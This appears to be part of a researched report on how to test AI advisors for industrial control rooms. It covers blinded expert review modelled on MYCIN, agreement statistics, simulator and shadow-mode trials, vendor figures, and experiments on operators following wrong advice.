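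Overlap between training and test questions is hard to remove completely. Hwang and colleagues trained their model on the official question banks for the reactor operators' exam, which also supply most of the exam's questions. They deleted 711 of the 4,289 banked questions because the wording matched a test question. But examiners write five of the 50 questions on each exam by modifying older ones, so the older version of a test question could have remained in the training data. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the scores somewhat.

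Each case should also end at the moment of decision, because later information, such as a laboratory result from an hour afterward, would give the advisor an advantage the operator didn't have. Someone outside the development team should choose the cases by a fixed rule, such as every upset in the last two years plus a random sample of quiet hours. The quiet hours show how often the advisor recommends something unnecessary.

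Testers can also change one reading and see whether the advice changes. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could choose the right maintenance action after a monitoring rule raised an alert. The best model scored 73.6%. When the researchers inverted the conditions so that the original answer no longer applied, it still chose that answer 63% of the time. For Mara's flood, a tester could hold the pressure difference steady instead of letting it rise, and check that the advice changes from cutting the steam to suspecting the gauge.

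Past cases can quickly expose wrong or inconsistent advice, but they can't show how the plant would have responded to it.

### The blinded test of MYCIN

The best model for expert review comes from medicine. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN to advise doctors on antibiotics, using rules based on specialists' judgement. In two early evaluations, specialists who knew they were judging a computer approved about 75% of its advice. The team had wanted 90% approval before letting doctors use it, but didn't know what score a human specialist would get. Some reviewers also seemed to hold the program to a different standard. One objected that a computer couldn't sense how sick the patient was.

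Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had received was included as a tenth prescription. Yu and colleagues put the prescriptions in a standard format and random order. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged them without knowing who wrote each one, or that one prescriber was a computer.

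| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

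The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, which suggests that 90% was never a realistic target. *The Problem of Evaluation* later gave the faculty's rating as 70 to 80% at best, but the highest faculty rating in these results was 62.5%.

MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings than the best faculty specialist, and when judged by a majority of evaluators, it tied with the treatment actually given. One of its three failures was an even split, in which four of the eight evaluators had chosen the same drug themselves. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but the results suggest it did about as well.

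The last column uses a different reference standard, whether the drugs would have worked against the microbe doctors eventually identified. By this standard, the lowest-rated faculty specialist did better than the highest-rated one. The doctors who treated the patients also missed nothing, partly because they often prescribed several drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough. Scoring by outcome alone rewards overprescribing, just as it would reward an operator who shut the unit down at every alarm.

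A plant can copy most of this design. For each recorded upset, the advisor and several operators say what they would do, using the same trends up to the same moment. Someone then adds what the crew actually did and rewrites all the answers in one format, because a language model's writing style could give it away. Each judge should hand in an answer before seeing the others. Yu and colleagues couldn't enforce this, and *The Problem of Evaluation* suggests that the other prescriptions may have influenced some evaluators' answers. The forms should also be short, since some reviewers in an earlier MYCIN study took more than a year to return theirs.

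Medical researchers still use blinded comparisons. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters scored an AI and human audiologists on the same simulated cases and rated the AI higher in 107 of 115 pairs. No one appears to have published a similar test of an advisor for a process plant or a nuclear control room. Alhazmi lists the lack of a comparison with human operators as a limitation of the Tennessee Eastman study.

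The nearest substitutes are written tests, such as the reactor operators' exam. In De Silva and colleagues' study, nine practitioners averaged 45%, far below the best model, though they answered only a small sample of the questions. The low score could mean that the questions need specialist knowledge, as the researchers conclude, or that the answer key leaves out some answers that are acceptable in practice. Judges who could accept more than one answer, as MYCIN's did, would help show which explanation is right.

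Blinded review removes prejudice for or against the computer, but not a mistaken belief that all the judges share. If the judges have an afternoon to think, the review also doesn't test whether the advice would have arrived in time.

### Agreement beyond chance

MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed. On average, two of them gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time, and some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance:

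κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, Mara and the advisor look at the same 100 recorded moments, and each recommends an action in 10 of them. They both recommend acting in 4 and both recommend doing nothing in 84, so they agree 88% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both recommend acting 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and doing nothing 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. An advisor that never recommended an action would agree with Mara 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

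Whether 0.33 is a good result depends on how well experts agree with each other. If Mara and Jonas reach 0.35 on the same moments, the advisor is about as close to Mara as a respected colleague is. If they reach 0.8, the advisor is missing something that both of them know. MYCIN's evaluators accepted 53.5% of the prescriptions, so chance agreement was about 50%. Their kappa was only about 0.18, which means no advisor could have agreed closely with all of them.

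*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) gives a similar comparison from a different field. Two people who rated the relevance of 280 papers had a kappa of 0.31 with each other, while the AI models' kappas with them were −0.01 and 0.17. The models fell short, but the realistic target was about 0.31, not 1.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If Mara and the advisor had each recommended acting at half of the moments, and had agreed on 88% of them, kappa would have been 0.76. Testers should therefore calculate the experts' kappa and the advisor's on the same cases, and buyers shouldn't compare kappas from different vendors' tests. If an advisor agrees with Mara much more closely than Jonas does, it has probably copied her habits as well as her skill.

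### In the simulator

Testers use a simulator to see what happens when the advice is followed. A script carries out each recommendation exactly, and testers compare the results with those of doing nothing, the plant's existing automation and a few simple alarm rules.

These comparisons can show that other methods match an impressive result. In Alhazmi's main test, the main language model and the best-known conventional control scheme for the simulated plant both avoided every shutdown, but the conventional scheme made about 12% more product. In the wider set of 192 runs, a set of nine simple rules kept the plant running in 191 and conventional control did so in 189. But the rules left the plant outside its operating limits for an average of 39 time steps per run, compared with 3 for conventional control. Testers should therefore report limit violations, lost production and unnecessary actions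 as well as shutdowns.

Testers should also score the diagnosis and the action separately. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) did this for a nuclear advisor, counting a correct diagnosis as only a partial success if the advice failed to stabilise the simulated reactor and it had to shut down.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the evidence supports the action, whether the advisor has the authority to propose it, whether the action follows procedure and what it would do to the plant. An action that fails any of these checks is rejected, however well it does on the others. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as valid answers when the evidence is poor or the decision belongs to someone else. This is sensible because a test that gives credit only for interventions would encourage builders to make an advisor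 that never expresses uncertainty.

The main weakness of simulator tests is that they can't reveal errors the advisor learned from the same simulator. Testers should therefore vary the simulator's drain rates, delays and equipment wear, and add frozen or missing sensors. The clock should keep running while the advisor works, so that slow advice counts against it.

### In shadow mode

Shadow mode exposes the advisor to the real plant's faulty sensors, odd operating habits and long quiet periods. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for robots and similar systems, both in isolation and in shadow mode. Shadow mode revealed problems with repeated retries that the isolated tests had missed completely, because the problems appeared only with live timing. The isolated tests caught every case in which an update made recovery from faults worse.

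Hiding the advisor's output from operators also gives a fair count of false warnings. If operators see a correct warning and act on it, they may prevent the upset, and the warning then looks false.

Shadow mode can't show what the advice would have achieved or give a fair comparison over a whole upset, because the plant responds to the operator's actions, not the advice. Suppose the advisor would have cut the steam by 8% at 02:20 and Mara cut it by 15%. Its advice at 02:28 is then for a situation Mara created. Only its first recommendation in each upset can be compared directly with hers, and a blinded panel can judge the two side by side.

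The trial also has to last long enough to include some upsets. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes 14 days of shadow mode when its security system for industrial plants moves to a new site, and the system can advance once its prediction error has stayed low for seven days in a row. A plant with 50 upsets a year would have about two in 14 days, and the system could pass after a week without any. Plants should base the length of an advisor's trial on the number of upsets it includes, which could easily take a year.

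One way to test an advisor is to show operators its advice from the start and ask them to grade it. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a similar plan for a control room at the physics laboratory CERN. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the software would compare their commands with its advice. This makes feedback easy to collect, but operators who have already seen a suggestion may follow it, so their agreement partly reflects the suggestion's influence on them.

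### Why most warnings can be false

Even an accurate forecast of rare events can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose an advisor checks for a coming upset every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. The plant has 50 upsets a year, each within a single five-minute window. If the advisor catches 90% of them and gives a false warning in only 0.5% of the other windows, it will give 45 correct warnings a year and about 525 false ones.

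| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset follows | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No upset follows | 525 | 104,545 | 105,070 |
| Total | 570 | 104,550 | 105,120 |

Only 45 of the 570 warnings, about 8%, are right. The operators get about 11 warnings a week, and ten of them are false. For half the warnings to be right, the false-warning rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.04%.

A vendor could truthfully call this advisor 99.5% accurate because it gives the right answer in nearly all the quiet windows, but software that never gave a warning would be even more accurate, at 99.95%.

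Counting windows can also be misleading, because one drifting sensor might cause 20 false warnings in a row, which an operator would experience as a single nuisance. Testers should count each run of warnings as one episode and explain how they grouped the warnings.

A low success rate may be acceptable if checking a warning takes ten seconds and a missed upset costs a million dollars, but it is a much bigger problem if each warning leads someone to cut production.

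### How many cases are enough

Serious errors in the advice may also be rare, so a test can easily miss them. If the advisor gives wrong advice in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a test of 300 cases finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%, at 95% confidence. For any test that finds no errors, this limit is about three divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. One error in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

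The rule is less accurate for very small tests, but the limits are still wide. MYCIN covered every treatable infection in ten cases, but that result is consistent with it missing up to 26% of them in similar patients.

At 50 upsets a year, a plant needs six years to collect 300 cases and 60 years to collect 3,000. A simulator can produce 3,000 in far less time, but a thousand slightly different versions of one valve failure don't count as a thousand independent cases. De Silva and colleagues generated 6,690 questions from 118 maintenance rules and calculated that the test's effective size was only about 130 cases. The test cases must also resemble those the advisor will face, so 300 correct answers in steady running are almost no evidence that it will give correct answers during start-up.

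Most plants will therefore never be able to show by testing alone that dangerous advice is extremely rare. For actions that could cause serious harm, they need fixed limits and independent shutdown systems that work even when the advice is wrong.

### Reading vendors' figures

Most figures for Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, such as the average of 5 to 10 minutes in Automation World, measure how early its warnings came. According to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), the 12-minute average at the Port Arthur refinery came from five drops in steam pressure. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) reports that average as "up to 12 minutes", which makes it a maximum. The latest figure, in Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*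 (2026), is 10 to 18 minutes.

Average warning time leaves out the events that the advisor missed, because they have no warning time. None of these reports gives the total number of pressure drops. Even if there were only five and the assistant caught them all, the true miss rate could be as high as 45%. The reports don't give the number of false warnings either. If 0.5% of five-minute windows produced a false warning, the assistant would give about 43 false warnings in a month, compared with the five correct ones.

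The 2026 report is more useful than most because it comes from a talk by Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, and includes a failure. A model that predicted the level in the coke drums was 75% accurate, but the refinery dropped it because drum switching depended on conditions the model didn't include. Another model, which predicted when the heater tubes would need cleaning, was also about 75% accurate, and Klein considered it promising. Whether 75% accuracy is good enough therefore depends on the decision the model supports. The heater model updated its forecast every two hours over a cycle of about a month, so each cycle produces about 350 forecasts but only one cleaning to test them against. At the time of the 2025 report, TotalEnergies had tested the model on a single cleaning.

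Klein also said that the accuracy of the pressure forecasts had "increased by 85%", which could mean several things, and that operators had acted on at least two alerts. Those alerts show some practical use but are far too few to estimate reliability. The refinery's own experts approved the assistant's guidance for alarms on more than 300 instrument tags. Their approval is a useful check, but as far as the report shows, they had no competing answers to compare the guidance with, much like the reviewers in MYCIN's early evaluations.

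Some vendors make broader claims. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* says that virtual advisors "replicate expert guidance", and Honeywell promises less experienced operators the knowledge of a veteran. A buyer should ask either company which experts it compared the advisor with, on which cases, and whether the judges knew whose advice they were rating.

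Results for start-up and shutdown need to be reported separately. If a unit spends 60 hours a year starting up, that is less than 1% of the year, so an advisor could be wrong for all 60 hours and still have an excellent annual average.

| Ask the vendor for | A useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| Missed events | Every upset in a stated period, whether the advisor caught it, and how early |
| False warnings | The number per week, how the vendor counted them, and whether operators could see them |
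| Choice of cases | The rule for including cases, who applied it, and how the vendor kept them out of the training data |
| Start-up and shutdown | Separate results, or a statement that the advisor switches itself off |
| Comparisons | Results on the same cases for experienced operators, existing automation and simple alarm rules |

A vendor may not have all of this, especially for a new product. The buyer can then make the purchase conditional on a shadow trial at its own plant, and agree on the reference standard and the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

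## Testing operators working with the advisor

An advisor can pass every test when tested alone and still not improve control-room performance, because operators may ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. A plant therefore also has to test how operators perform with the advisor and compare that with how the same operators perform now.

### Why a good advisor does not guarantee a good team

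*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, the kind an advisor is meant to help with.

In an invented example, an advisor is right in 85 of 100 upsets, and operators working alone are right in 70. When they work together, the operators follow the advisor's right recommendations 77 times and replace them with something worse 8 times. They also correct 5 of the 15 wrong recommendations. The team is therefore right 82 times, which is 12 more than the operators alone but 3 fewer than the advisor alone. The team does better than the advisor alone only if operators correct wrong recommendations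 more often than they replace right ones with something worse.

Most plants don't intend to let the advisor act by itself, so operators alone are the more useful baseline, and by that standard the average result is encouraging. The advisor's own score still matters because it shows that the operators' approval did slightly more harm than good. A manager who saw only the rise from 70 to 82 might conclude that their approval was a good safeguard.

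Teams of people and AI did best on tasks where people alone outperform AI alone, according to MIT Sloan. This is probably because people who know a task well can tell when the advice is wrong. If so, the inexperienced operators whom vendors most want to help are also the least able to check the advisor.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they used older AI than an advisor would use today. A better advisor is harder for operators to improve on. If it is right 97 times in 100, they have only three mistakes to catch, and even if they catch all three, overriding good advice four times makes the team worse than the advisor alone.

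### The formaldehyde-plant trial

Mietkiewicz and colleagues ran one of the few detailed trials of an advisor in a simulated process control room. Of their 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, 23 worked without the advisor and 25 with it. Both groups had the same plant displays and on-screen procedures, and the only difference was that the second group also had the advisor's suggestion box (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*).

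Participants trained on the day of the test, then dealt with three upsets lasting 15 to 18 minutes each. These were the failed nitrogen control, the failed main nitrogen supply and the cooling failure, which set off a flood of alarms.

These two groups are almost certainly groups 3 and 4 of the four-group experiment that Amazu and colleagues reported in 2025. The equipment matches, both papers have performance data for 21 people in each group, and a table in the 2024 paper labels the groups "G3" and "G4". Abbas and colleagues analysed the same two groups, and two further papers cover the data and the physical measurements. The five papers therefore give a buyer evidence from only one experiment.

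The table gives average times in seconds from the start of the fault.

| Upset | Measure | Without advisor | With advisor | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | First action | 276 | 107 | Yes |
| Nitrogen control | Setting the flow | 339 | 259 | No |
| Nitrogen supply | First action | 267 | 63 | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | Switching to the backup | 361 | 155 | Yes |
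| Cooling | First action | 190 | 117 | No |
| Cooling | "Response time" | 788 | 680 | No |

The strongest result is that participants with the advisor switched to the backup supply, which fixes the fault, more than three minutes sooner. Being quick to take the first action in the same upset is less impressive, because that action only put the nitrogen valve on manual, and the valve was working properly.

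Some of the time saved probably came from early warning. The advisor could report a fault before any alarm sounded, while the other group had to notice the falling readings or wait for an alarm. A simple alarm for "automatic control on, nitrogen flow very low" might have saved much of the same time without recommending anything. The trial can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the advice because no group received the warning alone.

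In the last row, a lower number may be worse. Amazu and colleagues define response time in the cooling upset as how long a participant lasted before the temperature spiked, up to 1,080 seconds. If the 2024 paper used the same definition, participants with the advisor lost control almost two minutes earlier on average, though the difference may be due to chance. But Mietkiewicz and colleagues count the lower time among the faster times that favour the advisor.

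A fast first action was also a poor sign of success. Amazu and colleagues built two statistical models to predict which participants would fail, and reaction time was not a useful predictor in either. The best predictors were the type of upset and the number of alarms that went off.

### Did participants understand the plant?

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. The first was the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that participants filled in after each upset. It has ten ratings, usually from 1 to 7, which combine into one score:

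SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how unstable, variable and complex the situation seemed, and supply is how much attention the person had available. An operator whose ratings total 14 for understanding, 15 for demand and 17 for supply gets a score of 16. If an advisor makes the upset seem simpler and demand drops to 9, the score rises to 22, although the operator understands the plant no better. SART is therefore a weak test of whether an advisor keeps people informed. In this trial, none of the ten ratings differed significantly between the groups.

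The second was the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which a researcher asks questions while the upset is under way. Participants with the advisor scored significantly lower overall, and lower on monitoring the plant and on intervening. Their planning scores were also slightly lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied too much on the advisor, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood more.

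That explanation is plausible, but the groups answered their questions at different times. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Experiment data* that most participants answered around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, while those with the advisor answered right after specific actions. Someone who has just changed a setting may not yet have checked the rest of the plant. Some of the gap could come from this timing, but there is no way to tell how much.

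Abbas and colleagues report that, among the participants with the advisor, those who followed its figures more closely tended to have higher SPAM scores. This doesn't fit the simple idea that following advice makes people stop thinking. Perhaps the more attentive participants were also better at keeping up with the suggestions.

Abbas and colleagues also contradict themselves about situation awareness. They report in their abstract and conclusion that the advisor increased it, but in their results, scores on both SART and SPAM were lower with the advisor, and their discussion agrees with the results. The paper therefore can't serve as evidence that an advisor improves awareness.

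SART predicted errors better than SPAM when Amazu and colleagues added both to one of their models. But participants filled in the SART questionnaire after the upset, when many would have known how it had gone. Someone who had just overheated the reactor would naturally report a poor grasp of the situation.

### Did the advisor reduce their workload?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues write in their abstract that the advisor can "reduce cognitive workload". Their main evidence comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall score, which is the average of the six ratings, did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither did mental demand, the rating closest to cognitive workload. Only frustration was significantly lower with the advisor.

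Even that result could be luck. If an advisor has no effect and researchers test six independent ratings at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The exact figure is different here because the ratings aren't fully independent. The advisor may have made the work less frustrating, but one positive result out of six is weak evidence for that.

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, review complaints that the questionnaire is so easy to use that researchers often adopt it without being clear about what it measures. They still chose it for their own experiment because it allows comparison with earlier work.

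Physical measurements don't rely on people reporting how they feel. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (2025), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues analysed such measurements from 41 people, apparently from the same experiment. Pupils widen with mental effort, and they were significantly narrower in the group with the advisor, by about 5% to 9% depending on the upset. That group's pulse was also 7 to 9 beats a minute lower, but the differences in pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance were not significant.

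The researchers interpret the narrower pupils as lower mental load. But pupils also respond to light, and the two groups looked at different parts of the screens. The analysis also appears to treat each person's three upsets as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even if the advisor did reduce mental effort, that isn't necessarily a benefit, because participants who thought less about the upset would have narrower pupils and might also score lower on SPAM.

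### The advisor against simpler help

The full experiment had 92 participants, 23 in each of four groups, and the 2025 analysis covers 87 of them. Each group had one more kind of help than the group before. The percentages are each group's chances of success, which the researchers estimated with two models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression.

| Group | Help | Supply upset, Bayesian network | Cooling upset, Bayesian network | Cooling upset, regression |
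|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper procedures | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| 2 | Prioritised alarms added | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| 3 | Procedures moved to the screen | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| 4 | Advisor added | 91% | 31% | 45% |

In the nitrogen control upset, nearly everyone succeeded, so the advisor could hardly improve the success rate, but it led to faster recovery, fewer alarms and fewer opened procedures. In the supply upset, participants with the advisor chose more accurate pump settings and let less air into the tank. In the cooling upset, participants with the advisor differed significantly from group 3 only in acknowledging more alarms. The advisor did not significantly reduce the rate of outright failure in any of the three upsets.

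The two models rank the groups differently for the cooling upset. The advisor group comes third of four in the Bayesian network but first in the regression. The regression appears to treat the group number as a quantity, like temperature, so its estimated results can only improve at every step from group 1 to group 4 or worsen at every step. This makes it unlikely to rank group 2 first. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction, so its ranking is more believable, although it is also based on about 20 people per group.

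With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If 36% of participants succeed without an advisor, comparing two groups of 21 has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the advisor raises success to about 76%. The cooling result therefore doesn't show that the advisor is useless in an alarm flood, although prioritising the alarms did significantly reduce failures there.

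### What the trial leaves untested

The participants were mostly students who had learned the simulator that day. Experienced panel operators might gain less from the advisor, because they would often recognise the fault without help, or more, because they could spot bad advice and ignore it. Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier trial of a support system for nuclear plants, in which errors and decision time both fell by 25%. Its participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. Neither trial used licensed operators, so neither shows whether experienced operators would gain more or less than the students did.

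A session of three upsets also can't show what happens after months of use. By then, operators may have learned when the advisor is unreliable, or they may have stopped checking it.

The biggest gap is that the testing barely covered how operators respond to wrong advice. Except in the first ten seconds of the supply upset, when the advisor named the wrong part as the cause, participants could do well just by following its recommendations. Abbas and colleagues treated the advisor's figures as ideal and scored participants on how closely they matched them. In such a trial, an operator who obeys without thinking looks the same as one who checks the advice and agrees with it.

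The trial also used only one style of advice, a short list of steps on a screen. Many newer products let users ask questions in ordinary language. Figliè and colleagues tested this approach with 134 industrial decision-makers, who were managers rather than panel operators but still somewhat closer to real users than students are. One group got answers from a chat system built on a language model, and the other read the same kind of factory data from a dashboard of charts and tables. Each person completed three tasks of increasing complexity.

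Chat reduced perceived workload overall and saved time on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither format was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer chat as the only basis for later decisions. The data stayed fixed while participants worked, unlike plant data during an upset. A plant considering a chat-based advisor should therefore keep trends and alarms visible beside it and test it on difficult upsets rather than rely on a smooth demonstration.

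### A trial for a plant's own operators

A plant can fill most of these gaps on its own training simulator. Suppose it has 20 panel operators qualified on the unit. Each handles 12 upsets over several sessions, six with the advisor and six without. Half of the operators use the advisor for upsets 1 to 6, and the other half use it for upsets 7 to 12. Both halves should include newcomers and veterans. Some operators should start with the advisor and others without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

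This design produces 120 runs with the advisor and 120 without, and lets testers compare each operator's results under both conditions. If the runs were independent, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 15%. Runs by the same operator tend to be similar, so the true chance may differ, and a statistician should check it before the trial starts.

In the runs without the advisor, operators should still get its early warnings, shown as ordinary alarms. Any difference between the runs with and without the advisor then comes from its diagnosis and recommended action. If there is no difference, the plant can buy better alarms instead of the advisor.

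The advisor should not be right every time. Each operator's six upsets with the advisor could be divided like this:

| Number | What the advisor does | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gives correct advice | How much it helps when it works |
| 1 | Gives a wrong but believable diagnosis | Whether operators follow it |
| 1 | Gives no warning, because the fault isn't on its list | Whether operators find the fault themselves |
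| 1 | Stops working halfway through | Whether operators know the plant's state well enough to carry on |

The wrong advice used in the trial should ideally come from mistakes the advisor made in shadow mode, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Testers should tell operators beforehand that the advisor can be wrong, but not when it will be. The wrong advice should come after at least two correct runs, because people may check everything once they have caught a mistake. Operators will probably still be more suspicious than on an ordinary night shift, so the trial may underestimate how often they would follow bad advice.

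Twenty operators will give 20 runs with wrong advice. If none of them follows it, the true rate of following wrong advice could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The other half of the operators face the same upsets without the advisor, which shows how often people handle them correctly on their own.

The main measure should be whether the plant stayed within its safe limits. Testers should also record whether the operator identified the right cause, how soon they took the action that fixed the fault, and how much production the plant lost. Testers can then run the same upsets with the script from the earlier simulator tests and compare the operators alone, the advisor alone, and the two together.

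Measuring how often operators accept advice is of little use unless testers separate good advice from bad. Figliè and colleagues list several definitions of excessive reliance, and the most demanding one suits this design. It compares two rates: how often people accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone, and how often they accept right advice when they would have been wrong alone. If the first rate is higher, the advisor misleads people more readily than it helps them. Testers can't know what the same operator would have done alone in the same run, but they can estimate it from the operators who had no advisor.

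To measure awareness, testers can pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask operators what the tank pressure is, what is causing the upset, and where the pressure will be in five minutes if nobody acts. Testers can then check the answers against the simulator's records. Every operator should get these questions at the same time after the fault, and whoever marks the answers should not know which operators had the advisor. For workload, the plant should choose one measure in advance, such as the overall NASA score, so that nobody can later pick whichever of the six ratings looks best.

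Testers should repeat the trial with new upsets after three and six months of use, because the first round can't show whether operators later start to check the advisor's suggestions less.

The plant also needs to set its stopping rules before the first run. Testers should halt the simulator trial if advice they believed was correct takes the simulated plant past a safety limit, and resume only when the builder knows why. The advisor should not go into the control room if operators fail the wrong-advice upsets clearly more often with it than without it. Eight failures in 20 runs with the advisor, against three without it, could still be chance, but waiting for statistical proof of harm would be too risky.

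If the advisor then goes on trial in the real control room, the shift supervisor should be able to switch it off without asking anyone. The supervisor should be required to switch it off if it recommends anything outside the plant's fixed limits, if a sensor it depends on fails, or if it gives more than an agreed number of false warnings in a week.

The plant should decide on the number of runs at the start and complete all of them, even if early results are good, unless a safety rule ends the trial. If testers instead check the results five times during a trial and stop as soon as a difference looks significant at the 5% level, an advisor with no effect has about a 14% chance of passing.

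## What operators do when the advice is wrong

People often follow wrong advice even when the readings that contradict it are one click away. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides some of the most detailed evidence. In this Berlin study, engineering students ran a simulated plant with an advisor that was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once.

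### Eighteen right diagnoses and one wrong one

The simulated plant keeps the air in a space capsule breathable by automatically controlling oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault, order the matching repair, and keep the affected readings in range by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If the diagnosis is wrong, the alarm stays on and the operator has to continue the manual control. The 56 students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, because control-room operators usually have more than one task at a time.

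The students spent a 4.5-hour session learning the plant and passed a test on its faults. Manzey and colleagues then randomly assigned them to four groups of 14. One group worked without an advisor. The other three had advisors that gave identical diagnoses but differed in how much they automated. The first only named the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the participant approved. The researchers told these three groups that the advisor was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

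The experiment ran for five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between them, the advisor diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed a nineteenth in the fourth block.

| | No advisor | Names the fault | Also lists actions | Also acts, once approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses in the first block, unaided | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
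| Correct diagnoses in blocks 2 to 4, when the advice was right | 91% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Average time to identify a fault, when the advice was right | Longer | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Participants who got the nineteenth fault wrong | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 (43%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Correct advice nearly eliminated mistakes, but the advice on the nineteenth fault was wrong and misled 18 of the 42 people who received it. Of the 14 people without an advisor, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. If having an advisor had made no difference, the unaided group would have done this much better only about 1% of the time. The differences between the three advisors could easily be due to chance, since one person's decision changes a group's figure by seven percentage points.

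The most automated advisor also sped up diagnosis by more than seven seconds, although it displayed the same diagnosis as the others. Its users apparently accepted the diagnosis sooner. Checking the hardest faults required two readings and two test adjustments to the plant, and this group often skipped the adjustments. Perhaps people who never had to operate the controls during a repair also stopped using them to test a diagnosis.

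### Checking without noticing

Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other 7 hadn't checked it. Manzey and colleagues could tell because each reading stayed hidden until someone clicked on it, and the software logged the clicks.

The log also recorded how long participants looked at each reading. Those who caught the mistake looked longer than they had during earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it looked no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of those who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in. A second experiment supported this, as four of the five people who checked everything and still went wrong couldn't correctly recall what they had seen.

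The same thing could happen at the nitrogen tank. Suppose the main supply has failed but the advisor diagnoses a control valve stuck shut. The operator opens the flow reading, which is very low, as it would be with a stuck valve. But the next reading shows the valve wide open. An operator who has confirmed the same diagnosis a dozen times may glance at that number, close the window and start adjusting a working valve. The plant's records would still show that the operator checked both readings.

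In earlier experiments on the same simulated plant, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, between 21% and 75% of participants made this kind of commission error by following a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the advisor fail were more likely to do so. No single figure from these experiments can therefore predict the rate in a control room.

Professional training does not prevent the error either. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2001 simulator experiment in which commercial pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses. Compared with having no advice, the pilots made more correct decisions when the advice was right and fewer when it was wrong. They mostly erred by following wrong advice even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it. Panel operators could likewise ignore evidence from outside the advisor,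 such as a field operator's report.

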